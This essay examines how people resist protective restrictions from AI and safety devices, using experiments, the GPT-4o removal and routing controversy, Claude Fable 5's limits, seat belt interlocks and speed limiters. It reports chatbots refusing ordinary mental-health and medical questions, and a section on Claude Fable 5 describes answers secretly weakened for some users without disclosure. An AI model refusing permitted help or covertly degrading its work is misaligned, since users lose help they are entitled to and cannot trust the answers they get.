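Average perceived loss of control was 0.36 points higher for the AI with benefits only than for human officials, and 1.29 points higher when the text also warned about dependency. As a rough estimate, the warning therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the increase, and the AI itself for the rest. To find out whether AI makes dependency worse, researchers would need a matching story about dependency on people, such as one about a private contractor that the government could no longer replace.

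The wording may also have exaggerated the results. One of the two questions about control was whether "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect people's lives. Participants given the contestability text on tax had just read that "an anonymous machine" made the important decisions, so some may have been repeating the text.

Participants' views on using AI changed too. Among those who read about human officials, 45.4% wanted the state to use more AI. (The paper gives the same figure for lack of control, which could be a coincidence or an error.) Only 23% of those who read about the benefits wanted more. Wuttke and colleagues think the description had largely satisfied participants' demand for AI, though some may instead have been uneasy about losing control. Among those who read about one of the three problems, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted the state to use less AI.

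None of the descriptions involved an AI that took away a person's options for their own good, and the questions were about control over government and unseen forces, not about a freedom the participant had just lost. So the experiment is better evidence about political opposition to AI than about reactance. It does suggest that people would object more to an arrangement in which nobody can explain, reverse or overrule what the machine does than to the machine itself. The third view, that people resist illegitimate authority, predicts roughly the same thing.

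### Help and prediction

Even AI help that people ask for can be unwelcome. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, had 761 American workers imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In the scenario, either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor helped them, and they either had or had not asked for the help. Participants then rated how much the helper threatened their sense of being competent and independent.

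| Average threat | Help from a colleague | Help from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The worker asked for it | 1.83 | 2.37 |
| The worker did not ask for it | 2.83 | 2.70 |

When workers had asked for help, they found ChatGPT more threatening than the colleague by about half a standard deviation. Harari and Amir suggest that people are comfortable asking a colleague because people help each other in turn, and that this doesn't extend to a machine. When the help came unasked, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. But workers were less willing to accept help from ChatGPT in both cases, so something other than threat must also have put them off.

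Customers don't usually ask for a transfer to be blocked, so these results suggest that they would find a block about equally threatening from an AI assistant or a clerk. A customer who had signed up for fraud protection is more like the people who asked for help, and might find the assistant more threatening than the clerk. These inferences go well beyond the evidence, since the workers lost no options and the threat was to their self-image rather than their freedom.

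In a second experiment, with 571 workers, an AI built into PowerPoint either offered to help or produced a draft without asking. Workers found both more threatening than help they had requested, and being able to decline the offer did not make it clearly less threatening than the unrequested draft. Perhaps they felt insulted by the suggestion that they needed help. If so, a mild warning about a transfer could hurt a customer's pride as much as a block.

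A machine that only predicts what someone will do might also seem to threaten their freedom. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, tested this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with a stranger. They trained an AI on about 15,700 earlier decisions to predict, from details such as age and income, whether a person would give up to a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. It was right about 62% of the time. Each of the 754 participants had 200 points, worth £2, and some saw the AI's prediction about them before deciding.

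Seeing a prediction directly from the AI did not make people significantly more likely to choose an amount outside the predicted range, although Gorny and colleagues had expected them to defy it in this way. People who saw the prediction directly did give less, 31.5% of the money on average compared with 35.8% among those who did not.

That is weak evidence of reactance. Someone who reads that they will give between 51 and 100 points might conclude that 51 is enough. Some participants were told that a human expert had found the AI unhelpful and decided not to show them its prediction, and they gave only about 29% even though they had no prediction to defy. The best sign of reactance came from a later analysis of people high in trait reactance. Among them, those who saw a prediction gave less, relative to the predicted range, than those who did not. But everyone could still give any amount,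 so this shows at most that some people dislike being predictable.

### Bots and human-like robots

*Psychological Reactance to the Algorithmic Management of Online Expressions* covers 2.89 million Wikipedia contributors and more than 70,000 articles on American politics from 2001 to 2010. When bots moderated content on topics that contributors cared about, those contributors tended to write with more political slant. This looks like the boomerang effect that reactance theory predicts.

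The pattern was stronger among contributors with stronger political biases and weaker among those with more experience of sensitive topics. It was also stronger after repeated moderation, which fits the concern that people may never get used to an AI's restrictions if each one is a new loss. But contributors may have been moderated more because they were already becoming more partisan. The moderation also protected the encyclopedia rather than the contributors. The main comparisons are across contributors and topics, so they do not show whether people would have reacted less to human moderators.

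Experiments suggest that robots can provoke more reactance when they seem more like people. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018) compared persuasion by an artificial agent without a robot body, by a robot that spoke and blinked, and by one that also moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with feeling. More of these social cues led to more reactance, especially when people felt involved in the task. *Poker Face Influence* likewise reports less reactance to a persuasive robot with few social cues. The ratings in the slider experiment would fit the idea that people take pressure more personally when it seems to come from someone.

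Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010), in *The Dominant Robot*, found that threatening robots cause reactance, particularly when their goals conflict with the person's. A protective AI can hardly avoid such a conflict, because it intervenes to stop people from doing what they are trying to do.

However, Sankaran and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pizzi and others in which people showed more reactance to digital assistants that were less human-like, especially when the assistant started the interaction. There may therefore be no general rule about whether a bank should make its assistant human-like.

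How independent an AI seems may matter more. In four experiments with 2,702 people, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) found that describing an AI as able to govern itself made AI seem more threatening than describing it as able to feel. An assistant that overrules its user shows a kind of independence, so it might seem threatening even without human features. But these participants only read descriptions, and the robots in the other experiments only tried to persuade people, so neither set of experiments shows how people react when a machine takes a choice away.

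### Where people prefer an algorithm

People do not reject machine decisions in general. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a survey of about 4,000 people who chose between a human and an algorithm in everyday situations. They chose the algorithm more often than media coverage would suggest. They mostly preferred whichever cost less, made fewer mistakes and decided faster, and they tended to stay with the one they started with. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to economic questions and found no bias against answers they believed came from an algorithm.

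People can prefer an algorithm without thinking it fair or accepting its right to decide. The rise in trust that Wuttke and colleagues found is closer to legitimacy than a preference is. Their text on welfare described an AI that would apply the same criteria to every applicant, free of human bias, which is the kind of neutrality that procedural justice calls for. But the AI it described would also assess applications within days instead of weeks, and people may have cared more about the speed.

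Whether people accept a machine's decision seems to depend on the task. Gorny and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people were willing to hand analytical decisions to machines but hesitated over social and moral ones. Judging a suspicious transfer can involve both kinds of decision. Spotting that an account number matches a known fraud is analytical, while deciding whether a man should send money to a woman he met online involves his hopes and his judgment of her. A customer might accept the assistant's decision in the first case and resent it in the second, even if it were equally accurate in both.

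Respondents in the Brookings survey also wanted a person involved when the stakes were higher, which is when a protective AI would be most useful. It may not be enough for a person to approve the system in advance. In the dictator game, people who learned that a human expert had approved the AI's predictions gave almost exactly as much as those who got them straight from the AI. Wuttke and colleagues' contestability text on tax described officials who signed every assessment but had no time to check them. Across the three topics, people felt much less in control after reading a contestability text than after reading about human officials. If a bank wanted human involvement to reassure its customers, it would probably have to give staff enough time to examine a blocked transfer and the power to release it.

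## What happened when chatbot companies restricted their users

Most experiments on reactions to AI ask people to imagine a restriction, or take away an option that mattered only in the experiment. In 2025 and 2026, two chatbot companies restricted products that people were already using in their work and private lives. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, removed a popular model and then began sending sensitive conversations to a model the user hadn't picked. Anthropic secretly limited how much its Claude Fable 5 model would help people build advanced AI. Only OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations was clearly meant to protect the users it restricted.

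### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In early August 2025, OpenAI made its new GPT-5 model the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It presented the change as an upgrade to its most advanced model, and some users complained that they had no warning. Within hours, people were posting petitions and describing GPT-4o as a lost friend. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

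GPT-4o remained available for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. It said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI had since given its newer models more personality and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

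Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported three days before the deadline that users were protesting again, but this time OpenAI went ahead and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Software developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Less than four weeks after removing GPT-4o, OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, one of the models it had made friendlier in response to the first protest.

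OpenAI reversed the first removal but not the second. Nobody seems to have tracked the same users' feelings through both, which could have helped test whether people rationalize a loss once it is final. Even if users reacted more calmly to the second removal, its finality might not be the reason, since by February they had also had two weeks' notice and six months to try the alternatives.

The episode is also weak evidence about how people react to protective restrictions, because OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o to stop its users from harming themselves. Some users found GPT-5 colder and less creative. Like the women in Miami who had to switch detergents, they may have objected mainly to the replacement.

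### What the protesters wrote

The most detailed study of the first protest is Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. It covers 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, made by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% expressed dependence on it as a tool. One user compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants.

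Lai then tested whether people who wrote about losing a choice were more likely to protest in terms of rights, such as consent or a say in the company's decisions. A program searched the posts for phrases about rights and phrases about grief and betrayal. It found rights-based language in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a lost choice and 14.9% of the others. Language about grief and betrayal was also more common in the first group (19.3% against 13.4%), but that difference was not statistically significant. The next table divides the posts by how strongly they described the loss.

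| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Share with rights-based language |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only indirectly | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| As the removal of a choice | 41 | 14.6% |
| In coercive terms, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% |

The difference comes almost entirely from the last row. People who wrote only that OpenAI had removed a choice used rights-based language no more often than everyone else. The 51.6% is only 16 of 31 posts. The ten most active accounts wrote 28.1% of all posts in the study, so a few people could have written many of those 16.

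Even a larger difference would be only a correlation among people who had joined the conversation about the protest. To find out whether losing a choice turns unhappy users into protesters, a researcher would also need data on users who lost GPT-4o and said nothing. The causation could run the other way, since someone who has decided to argue about users' rights is likely to call the change "forced" to help the argument. Or the angriest users may be the ones who both call the change "forced" and argue about rights.

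The program also found at most about one in six of the posts that human readers judged to be about lost choice, so many of the posts it counted as "others" were about lost choice too. Lai describes the results as associations but also concludes that the coercive removal of choice was a key catalyst for the protest. The evidence is compatible with reactance but too weak to support that conclusion.

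Relatively few posts were about moving to another company's chatbot. Lai suggests that many users thought their companion existed only inside GPT-4o, so they could not take it elsewhere and had to persuade OpenAI to bring it back. However, people who had already left had little reason to post under a hashtag asking OpenAI to keep the model.

### Sending sensitive conversations to another model

On 2 September 2025, less than a month after the first protest, OpenAI announced a restriction meant to protect users. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a plan for ChatGPT to soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through a request before answering. The switch would happen whichever model the user had selected, because OpenAI's tests showed that reasoning models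 followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

Users could still discuss anything they had discussed before, but they could not insist that their chosen model answer. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not switch routing off, which made it a hard restriction, though only on the choice of model.

OpenAI had announced the plan in advance, but ChatGPT did not tell users when it switched models. After users noticed and complained, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, posted an explanation that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. Turley wrote that OpenAI was testing the system, that it switched models one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

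Turley also described the triggers as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress. The Decoder reported on a user's tests in which harmless personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's persona. People who had read the September announcement might reasonably have thought routing would never affect them.

Many of the complaints came from subscribers who felt they were paying to choose a model. One called the switches "silent overrides", and Nield compared the experience to watching television with parental controls locked on in a house without children. When OpenAI later invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1, the thread drew more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes within hours, according to The Decoder. People wrote that ChatGPT had switched models when they complained about work or described violence in a Dungeons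 & Dragons game. They asked OpenAI to let paying customers turn routing off, and OpenAI replied that it had a lot of feedback to work on.

These users were not typical. According to The Decoder, most people who use ChatGPT never explore the different models, and many don't know the differences between them. Under Brehm's theory, someone who never knew they could choose a model should feel no reactance when OpenAI overrides the choice. Routing may therefore have angered a small group of experienced users while most people barely noticed it.

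The people who complained had also recently protested until OpenAI restored GPT-4o. Many wanted to use that model, and routing took it away again in the conversations where they valued its warmth most. They had good reason to think protest would work again, so a company that introduced the same system without this history might face less resistance.

The complaints don't clearly support any one view of resistance. Users objected to losing the choice, which fits the view that people resist the loss itself. They also objected to OpenAI's failure to tell them and to being treated like children, which fits the view that people resist illegitimate authority. Their complaint that the system misread harmless messages could come from someone who would have welcomed an accurate system.

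### Whether routing protected anyone

OpenAI has published some evidence that the problem was real. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated how many of its weekly users showed signs of three problems:

- 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.
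- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI also asked mental health professionals to compare answers from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5, depending on the problem. Users who insisted on keeping GPT-4o for these conversations were asking for the model that experts judged worse at handling them.

This evidence covers only the quality of the answers, so it does not show that users were better off. Some may have stopped confiding in ChatGPT once its tone changed. The professionals also agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases. OpenAI accepts that a system looking for such rare problems will flag some people who don't have them. Those people lose their chosen model and gain nothing from the protection, and they seem to have written many of the complaints.

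### Being refused help with a mental health problem

People in real distress may react differently from users whose jokes or stories set off a safety system. In August 2025, before routing began, Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who had used chatbots for mental health support, all in the United States, for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026). They then interviewed 10 of the professionals and 6 of the users. They counted it as a refusal if a chatbot either openly declined to help or changed the subject.

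Survey participants read examples of refusals and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals. Together, the two groups expected slight harm in the short term (3.49) and a roughly neutral effect in the long term (4.07). The researchers took the examples from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly share bad experiences, so typical refusals may be better than these ratings suggest.

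The users interviewed reacted in different ways. When one man mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot said it could not give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He felt infantilised because he already knew he could see one. A woman felt ashamed the first time a chatbot refused her request. Another user switched to Google's Gemini when ChatGPT stopped giving them the help they wanted.

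One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT refused to continue, and felt he was losing a friend. Looking back, he thought it had been right to tell him to get help, and wished he had listened sooner. A company would hope for this change of mind, but he also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. The woman who had felt shame did not see a crisis line as a safe alternative, because she feared for her privacy and thought an unnecessary call could bring the police to someone's door.

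This fits Schumpe and Leander's suggestion that people want a forbidden option less when they have another way to reach the same goal. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a crisis and gives a phone number offers an alternative only if the person can and will call. Similarly, a payment assistant that blocks a transfer and tells the customer to visit a branch offers little help to someone whose nearest branch is an hour away.

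Not everyone who accepted a refusal felt better. One participant came to see the chatbot as a machine trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. An approval survey might count this person as less resistant, even though the refusal had left them without support.

Both users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits before people came to depend on them. One user preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject because she could tell when the chatbot was refusing. Her preference may be unusual, since participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* reacted worst to outright refusals. The interviews included only six users, all volunteers, so they can show that these reactions occur but not how common they are. The users had also sought out the chatbot's help, so a refusal may have felt more like abandonment than a loss of freedom.

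### Age checks and different rules for adults

Users complained that OpenAI was treating them like children, and part of its response was to separate adults from minors. In September it promised parental controls within a month. Parents would be able to link their account to their child's if the child was at least 13, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if ChatGPT detected that the child was in acute distress. Rules for age-appropriate answers would be on by default.

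In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he said that it now had better tools and would relax the limits in most cases, and that verified adults could get erotica from around December. By the end of January 2026, OpenAI had introduced a system in most of its markets that predicts whether a user is under 18. But it was still working on a version of ChatGPT for adults, and on reducing unnecessary refusals and preachy answers.

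Age checks resolve only part of the complaint about routing. They could free an adult novelist from rules meant for teenagers, but routing was designed for people in distress, many of whom are adults. If OpenAI relaxed its limits for every adult, that would include adults in crisis. To keep routing distressed adults, it would still have to work out who was distressed, and it would still annoy the people it misjudged.

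Adults whom age prediction mistakes for teenagers also have a new reason to object, since they may have to prove their age to get their options back.

Lawmakers were meanwhile considering firmer limits. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors. In October 2025, California's governor approved SB 243, which Tang and colleagues describe as requiring chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines. If resistance fades once a restriction is settled, it should fade sooner under a law like this than under a policy that OpenAI might withdraw at short notice.

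### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When users asked it for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity or biology, it openly passed the request to a less capable model. But in the original system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic wrote that limits on helping to develop the most advanced language models would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic has since replaced that passage.

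Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers: changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal activity, and giving the model a small amount of extra training. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company set the limits because it was concerned about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted to stop people who would ignore the terms. None of this protects the user. The equivalent would be a payment assistant that secretly worked badly for customers who were building a rival assistant.

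Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5 quickly drew criticism from open-source researchers, AI safety experts and former Anthropic employees, groups that often disagree with each other (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

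The limits affected so few requests that most of the critics probably lost little or nothing themselves. Their anger therefore fits the third view better than the first. Howard in particular challenged Anthropic's right to decide who could do this research. But some critics did research close to what Anthropic was restricting, so they also had a personal interest in the outcome.

Hiding the limits may also have made many more people feel restricted. Users knew the limits existed but not when they applied, so a researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 about training a model could no longer tell whether a limit had caused it. A visible limit on 3 requests in 10,000 would have given the people who made the other 9,997 much less reason to worry.

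Anthropic apologised within about a day and promised to make the limits visible. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. It said hidden safeguards could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly while wrongly restricting very few people, but it now called this "the wrong tradeoff". Under the new rules, a flagged request would go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user would see a notice every time. Developers using Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface would get a reason for any refusal.

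The visible notices told users about the limits but did not restore the option they had lost, and some users may have ended up with more restrictions. A spokesperson told Goldman that people might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the system. Willison welcomed the notices but thought it would be much better to drop the limits. Anthropic later loosened a different set of limits on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in testing.

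### How many people minded

Protest changed how the companies restricted users more than whether they did. GPT-4o's users kept it for six more months and got friendlier models afterwards, while Fable 5's users got a notice. It is hard to say how many people wanted more than this, because a small number of committed users can produce much of the protest.

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% suggests that few people cared enough about GPT-4o to keep using it, though it probably understates how many liked the model. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, and routing sometimes overrode their choice. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, even 0.1% of them would be 500,000 people, more than a thousand times the number of accounts in Lai's study.

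Cancellations would be better evidence than posts, because people who cancel give up a service they were paying for. Neither company seems to have published how many customers cancelled over these restrictions. Even a rise in cancellations in August 2025 would be hard to interpret, since people could have left because they disliked GPT-5 rather than because they had lost a choice. OpenAI could directly measure how many people leave over a protective restriction by turning routing off for a random group of subscribers and comparing their cancellation rate with that of the other subscribers.

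## How firm the restriction is and how often it is wrong

A more accurate system would satisfy the ChatGPT users who minded being misread, but not those who minded losing the model they had chosen. These two complaints are easier to tell apart with safety devices, because some restrict people more firmly than others and engineers have sometimes measured how often the devices are wrong.

### The car that would not start

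The seat belt interlock was firm and faulty. In the early 1970s only 12% to 15% of Americans wore seat belts, and no law required them to, according to *Buckling Up* (2004), a Transportation Research Board report for the US National Academies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with airbags, but carmakers were not ready. In 1972 NHTSA began letting them install a warning light and buzzer instead. Drivers often silenced the buzzer by buckling the belt behind them or tying a knot in it.

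From August 1973, NHTSA required an interlock in new cars that had no automatic protection. The engine would start only if the people in front sat down and then buckled their belts, or at least pulled them out more than four inches. Observers at 138 sites later found that 59% of drivers wore a belt in 1974 cars, which had the interlock, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had the buzzer. A study in 19 cities found rates of 67% and 28%.

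Nobody seems to have counted how many drivers defeated the interlock, but these figures allow a rough estimate. At the 138 sites, 41% of drivers in cars designed not to start without a belt on were not wearing one. Some had probably disconnected the interlock, while others had only pulled the belt out, or had unbuckled after starting and put up with the warning sound. The Transportation Research Board reports that belt use fell over time as many drivers disconnected the device or found a way around it.

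NHTSA could have predicted this from a study of rental cars that it funded before the rule. A third of drivers said they would disconnect the system if their own car had it. That was true of drivers with only a buzzer as well as those with an interlock, so a device can annoy people without being firm. But drivers with the more demanding systems liked them less and were more likely to say they would disconnect or modify them.

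The interlock also had faults that would have annoyed even people with no objection to seat belts. The sensors that detected whether a seat was occupied were unreliable, and many people found the belts clumsy and uncomfortable. Drivers could not let the engine idle without buckling up. Decades later, General Motors found that 70% of drivers buckled up only after starting the car. If many drivers in 1974 had the same habit, the interlock must often have stopped people who were about to buckle up anyway.

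Congress ended the requirement in October 1974, after about 14 months. It also barred NHTSA from requiring warning buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. The ban on stronger devices was still in force thirty years later. The short reminder that replaced the interlock had almost no effect on belt use. In a study at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of people driving rental cars with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those without it.

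Faulty sensors don't fully explain the opposition. For the 2004 report, NHTSA showed people four newer devices, including one that kept the car out of gear until they buckled up. More than 85% thought this device would be effective, but fewer than half found it acceptable. People who rarely or never wore a belt objected most strongly, and about 12 of 17 rejected it. By then three-quarters of Americans wore seat belts, and the Transportation Research Board points out that habitual wearers would almost never notice such a device. In 1974, a similar device affected nearly everyone who bought a new car.

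People may accept protection more readily when they don't have to do anything. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection two to one over policies that forced people to wear seat belts. An airbag protects drivers without taking away an option. Similarly, if a bank could recover stolen money, the payment assistant would have less reason to block payments.

### What a firmer speed limit would save

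Researchers have better estimates for intelligent speed assistance, because a British trial recorded how people drove with it. In the trial, 79 drivers used cars equipped with the system for six months (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008, *Executive Summary of Project Results*). For the middle four months, the car would not accelerate past the speed limit unless the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel or pushed the accelerator to the floor.

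*Speed Limit Adherence and its Effect on Road Safety and Climate Change* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2008) uses the recorded speeds to estimate how many accidents each type of system would prevent in Great Britain. The first column of figures in the table shows the estimates if every suitable vehicle had the system, and the second shows them if vehicles acquired it gradually over 60 years.

| Type of speed assistance | Fewer injury accidents | Fewer fatal accidents, 2010–2070 |
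|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 3% | 9% |
| A limit the driver can override | 12% | 25% |
| A limit the driver cannot override | 29% | 44% |

*The adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance by private motorists* (Day, Norman and colleagues, 2023) describes the first set of figures as reductions in serious injuries and attributes them to a 2012 paper by Lai and others. But the 2008 report and *The Science Behind Intelligent Speed Assistance* (Carsten, 2016) both give them as reductions in accidents that injure anyone.

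The estimate for the hard limit is the least certain, because nobody in the trial drove with one. The researchers based it on the miles in which drivers chose not to override the system. Drivers presumably left the system on when they were in less of a hurry, so these miles may not show how they would drive if they had no choice. The estimate also assumes that nobody tampers with the limiter, which is doubtful given the interlock's history.

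Drivers overrode the limit for 16% of the distance on 70 mph roads and 13% on 20 mph roads, but for only 2% to 8% on other roads. Young drivers, men, and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed were the most likely to override it. Satisfaction with the system dipped when it was first switched on, then rose. At the end, 56% of participants approved of making all drivers use speed assistance.

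The trial also produced a possible sign of reactance. After driving with the limiter, participants intended to speed less but believed more strongly that speeding would make them feel good. This fits Brehm's prediction that people want an option more when it is restricted, although these drivers could override the limiter at any time. But the trial had no comparison group, and people who volunteer to drive with a speed limiter may be unusually tolerant of one.

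### Where people would set the limit

American drivers seem to care at least as much about when a system intervenes as about how. Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *ISA in the USA?*, asked 1,802 of them to rate one of three systems: a warning, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or a speed limiter. More than 60% would accept the warning, somewhat more than would accept the pedal or the limiter. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences between respondents, but people were still more likely to say they would keep the pedal switched on than the limiter.

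How far over the limit drivers could go before the system intervened made a larger difference. Only a quarter to a third of drivers would accept any of the three systems if it intervened at 1 or 2 mph over the limit, but majorities would accept it at 10 mph over. Many drivers apparently feel entitled to go a few miles per hour over the limit. People might likewise resist a payment assistant less if it blocked only suspicious transfers that could ruin them, though it would then let many small frauds through.

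The survey covered the kinds of system that European rules allow, which drivers can override, so it provides little evidence about a hard limit. In a British survey that included one, Carsten, Lai and colleagues sorted 1,459 drivers by what they would buy. They found that 490 would choose a limiter they could not override, 503 would choose one they could, and 466 wanted neither. Some of those who wanted neither still preferred the hard limiter when they had to pick one. Support for the hard limiter was much higher than in California, where six of 286 people preferred a system that controlled their speed, but the surveys described the choices differently and took place in different countries and decades.

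People may also accept a restriction less readily when others are free of it. In Reagan and Cicchino's survey, acceptance was higher when more of the cars on the road would have the technology. *Stakeholder perspectives on the adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance* (Day, Norman and colleagues, 2024) reports that drivers in the British trial felt at a disadvantage to those who could still go faster. A rule that covers only new cars creates this problem, because for years most other cars will still be free to overtake.

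### Speed limits that the car gets wrong

These surveys mostly asked about systems that work. In June 2026, Thatcham Research, which tests cars for British insurers, published road tests of three cars with intelligent speed assistance. European regulators judge accuracy by the share of the distance over which a car shows the correct limit. Thatcham also checked whether the car was right each time the limit changed. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports both results.

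| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Worst | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The measures differ because a car can travel for miles between changes in the speed limit and display the right limit all the way. A driver is more likely to notice the changes. On a journey with 20 changes, the worst car would get about five wrong and the best about two. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5 mph and 100 mph. The worst car, which Auto Express identifies as the MG ZS, still met the European standard.

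Thatcham blames these errors for drivers switching the system off. That is plausible, but the tests measured the cars, not the drivers, so they do not show how many people switch it off or why. Drivers who want to speed also have a reason to complain about the accuracy of a system that stops them.

An error matters more when the restriction is firm. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, from the European car-safety programme, notes that displaying too high a speed limit can be dangerous and displaying too low a limit can frustrate drivers. But if a car with a hard limiter misread a motorway limit as 5 mph, the result would be dangerous as well as frustrating. An accuracy of 90% might be tolerable for advice but unacceptable for a hard restriction.

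### When a hard limit is worth the risk of repeal

A firmer restriction prevents more harm while it lasts, but may be less likely to last. Suppose a government must choose between a hard speed limiter that would prevent 29% of injury accidents and an overridable one that would prevent 12%. The overridable limiter is certain to survive. The hard limiter survives with probability p, and prevents nothing if the public forces its repeal. Its expected benefit is then 29p, so it is the better choice only if

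29p > 12, or p > 12/29 ≈ 41%.

A hard limiter could therefore be more likely to fail than to survive and still be the better bet. The answer depends on the assumptions, however:

- The estimates may be wrong. Carsten and Tate (2005), in *Intelligent speed adaptation*, predicted that a hard limiter would prevent only 20% of injury accidents. If the figure for the overridable limiter stayed at 12%, the hard one would need a 60% chance of surviving.
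- Fatal accidents give a different answer from injury accidents. On the 60-year estimates of 44% and 25%, the hard limiter would need a chance of about 57%.
- Some drivers would defeat the hard limiter. If 41% of them did, as with the interlock at its worst, and they were otherwise typical drivers, its benefit would fall from 29% to about 17%. It would then need a 70% chance of surviving. The fastest drivers would probably be the keenest to defeat it, which would raise the figure further.
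- Repeal might not come at once. If each year brought the same benefit, a hard limiter that lasted 25 years would prevent as much as an overridable one that lasted 60. The interlock requirement lasted little more than one.

Repealing the hard limiter may leave nothing in its place, because a government might not be able to fall back on the overridable one. If it always could, trying the hard limiter first would carry little risk. But when Congress banned interlocks in 1974, it also banned long buzzers, and the reminder that remained was nearly useless. The Transportation Research Board concluded that when drivers defeat a device, its effectiveness "may reduce to zero".

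Nobody has a good estimate of p for a protective AI, and one American repeal is not enough to estimate it from. The interlock might have done better if its sensors had been reliable or if NHTSA had tested it properly before requiring it. Edinburgh Napier University's *Adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance in UK Vehicles* (2024) reports that half of the British transport experts who favoured systems that intervene thought governments could start with advisory ones to build trust. That could make a firmer system more likely to survive, but it would mean several years with a system that prevents about 3% of injury accidents.

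There is also a risk that speed assistance never moves beyond advice. A draft of the European law would have required a system that intervenes but lets drivers override it, but the final version let carmakers choose a warning instead. In the United States, the IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft by the insurers' road-safety institute, aims to balance effectiveness with acceptance. Its requirements cover the speed limit display and the warnings, the parts of speed assistance that people mind least and that prevent the fewest accidents.

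### A drug alert that worked too well

Errors can stop a restriction from working even when people do not rebel against it. Hospital computers warn doctors when two drugs are dangerous together, but so many warnings appear that doctors start to ignore them. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, notes that clinicians especially ignore warnings they think are unimportant. This looks more like fatigue than reactance, and a firmer alert is an obvious remedy.

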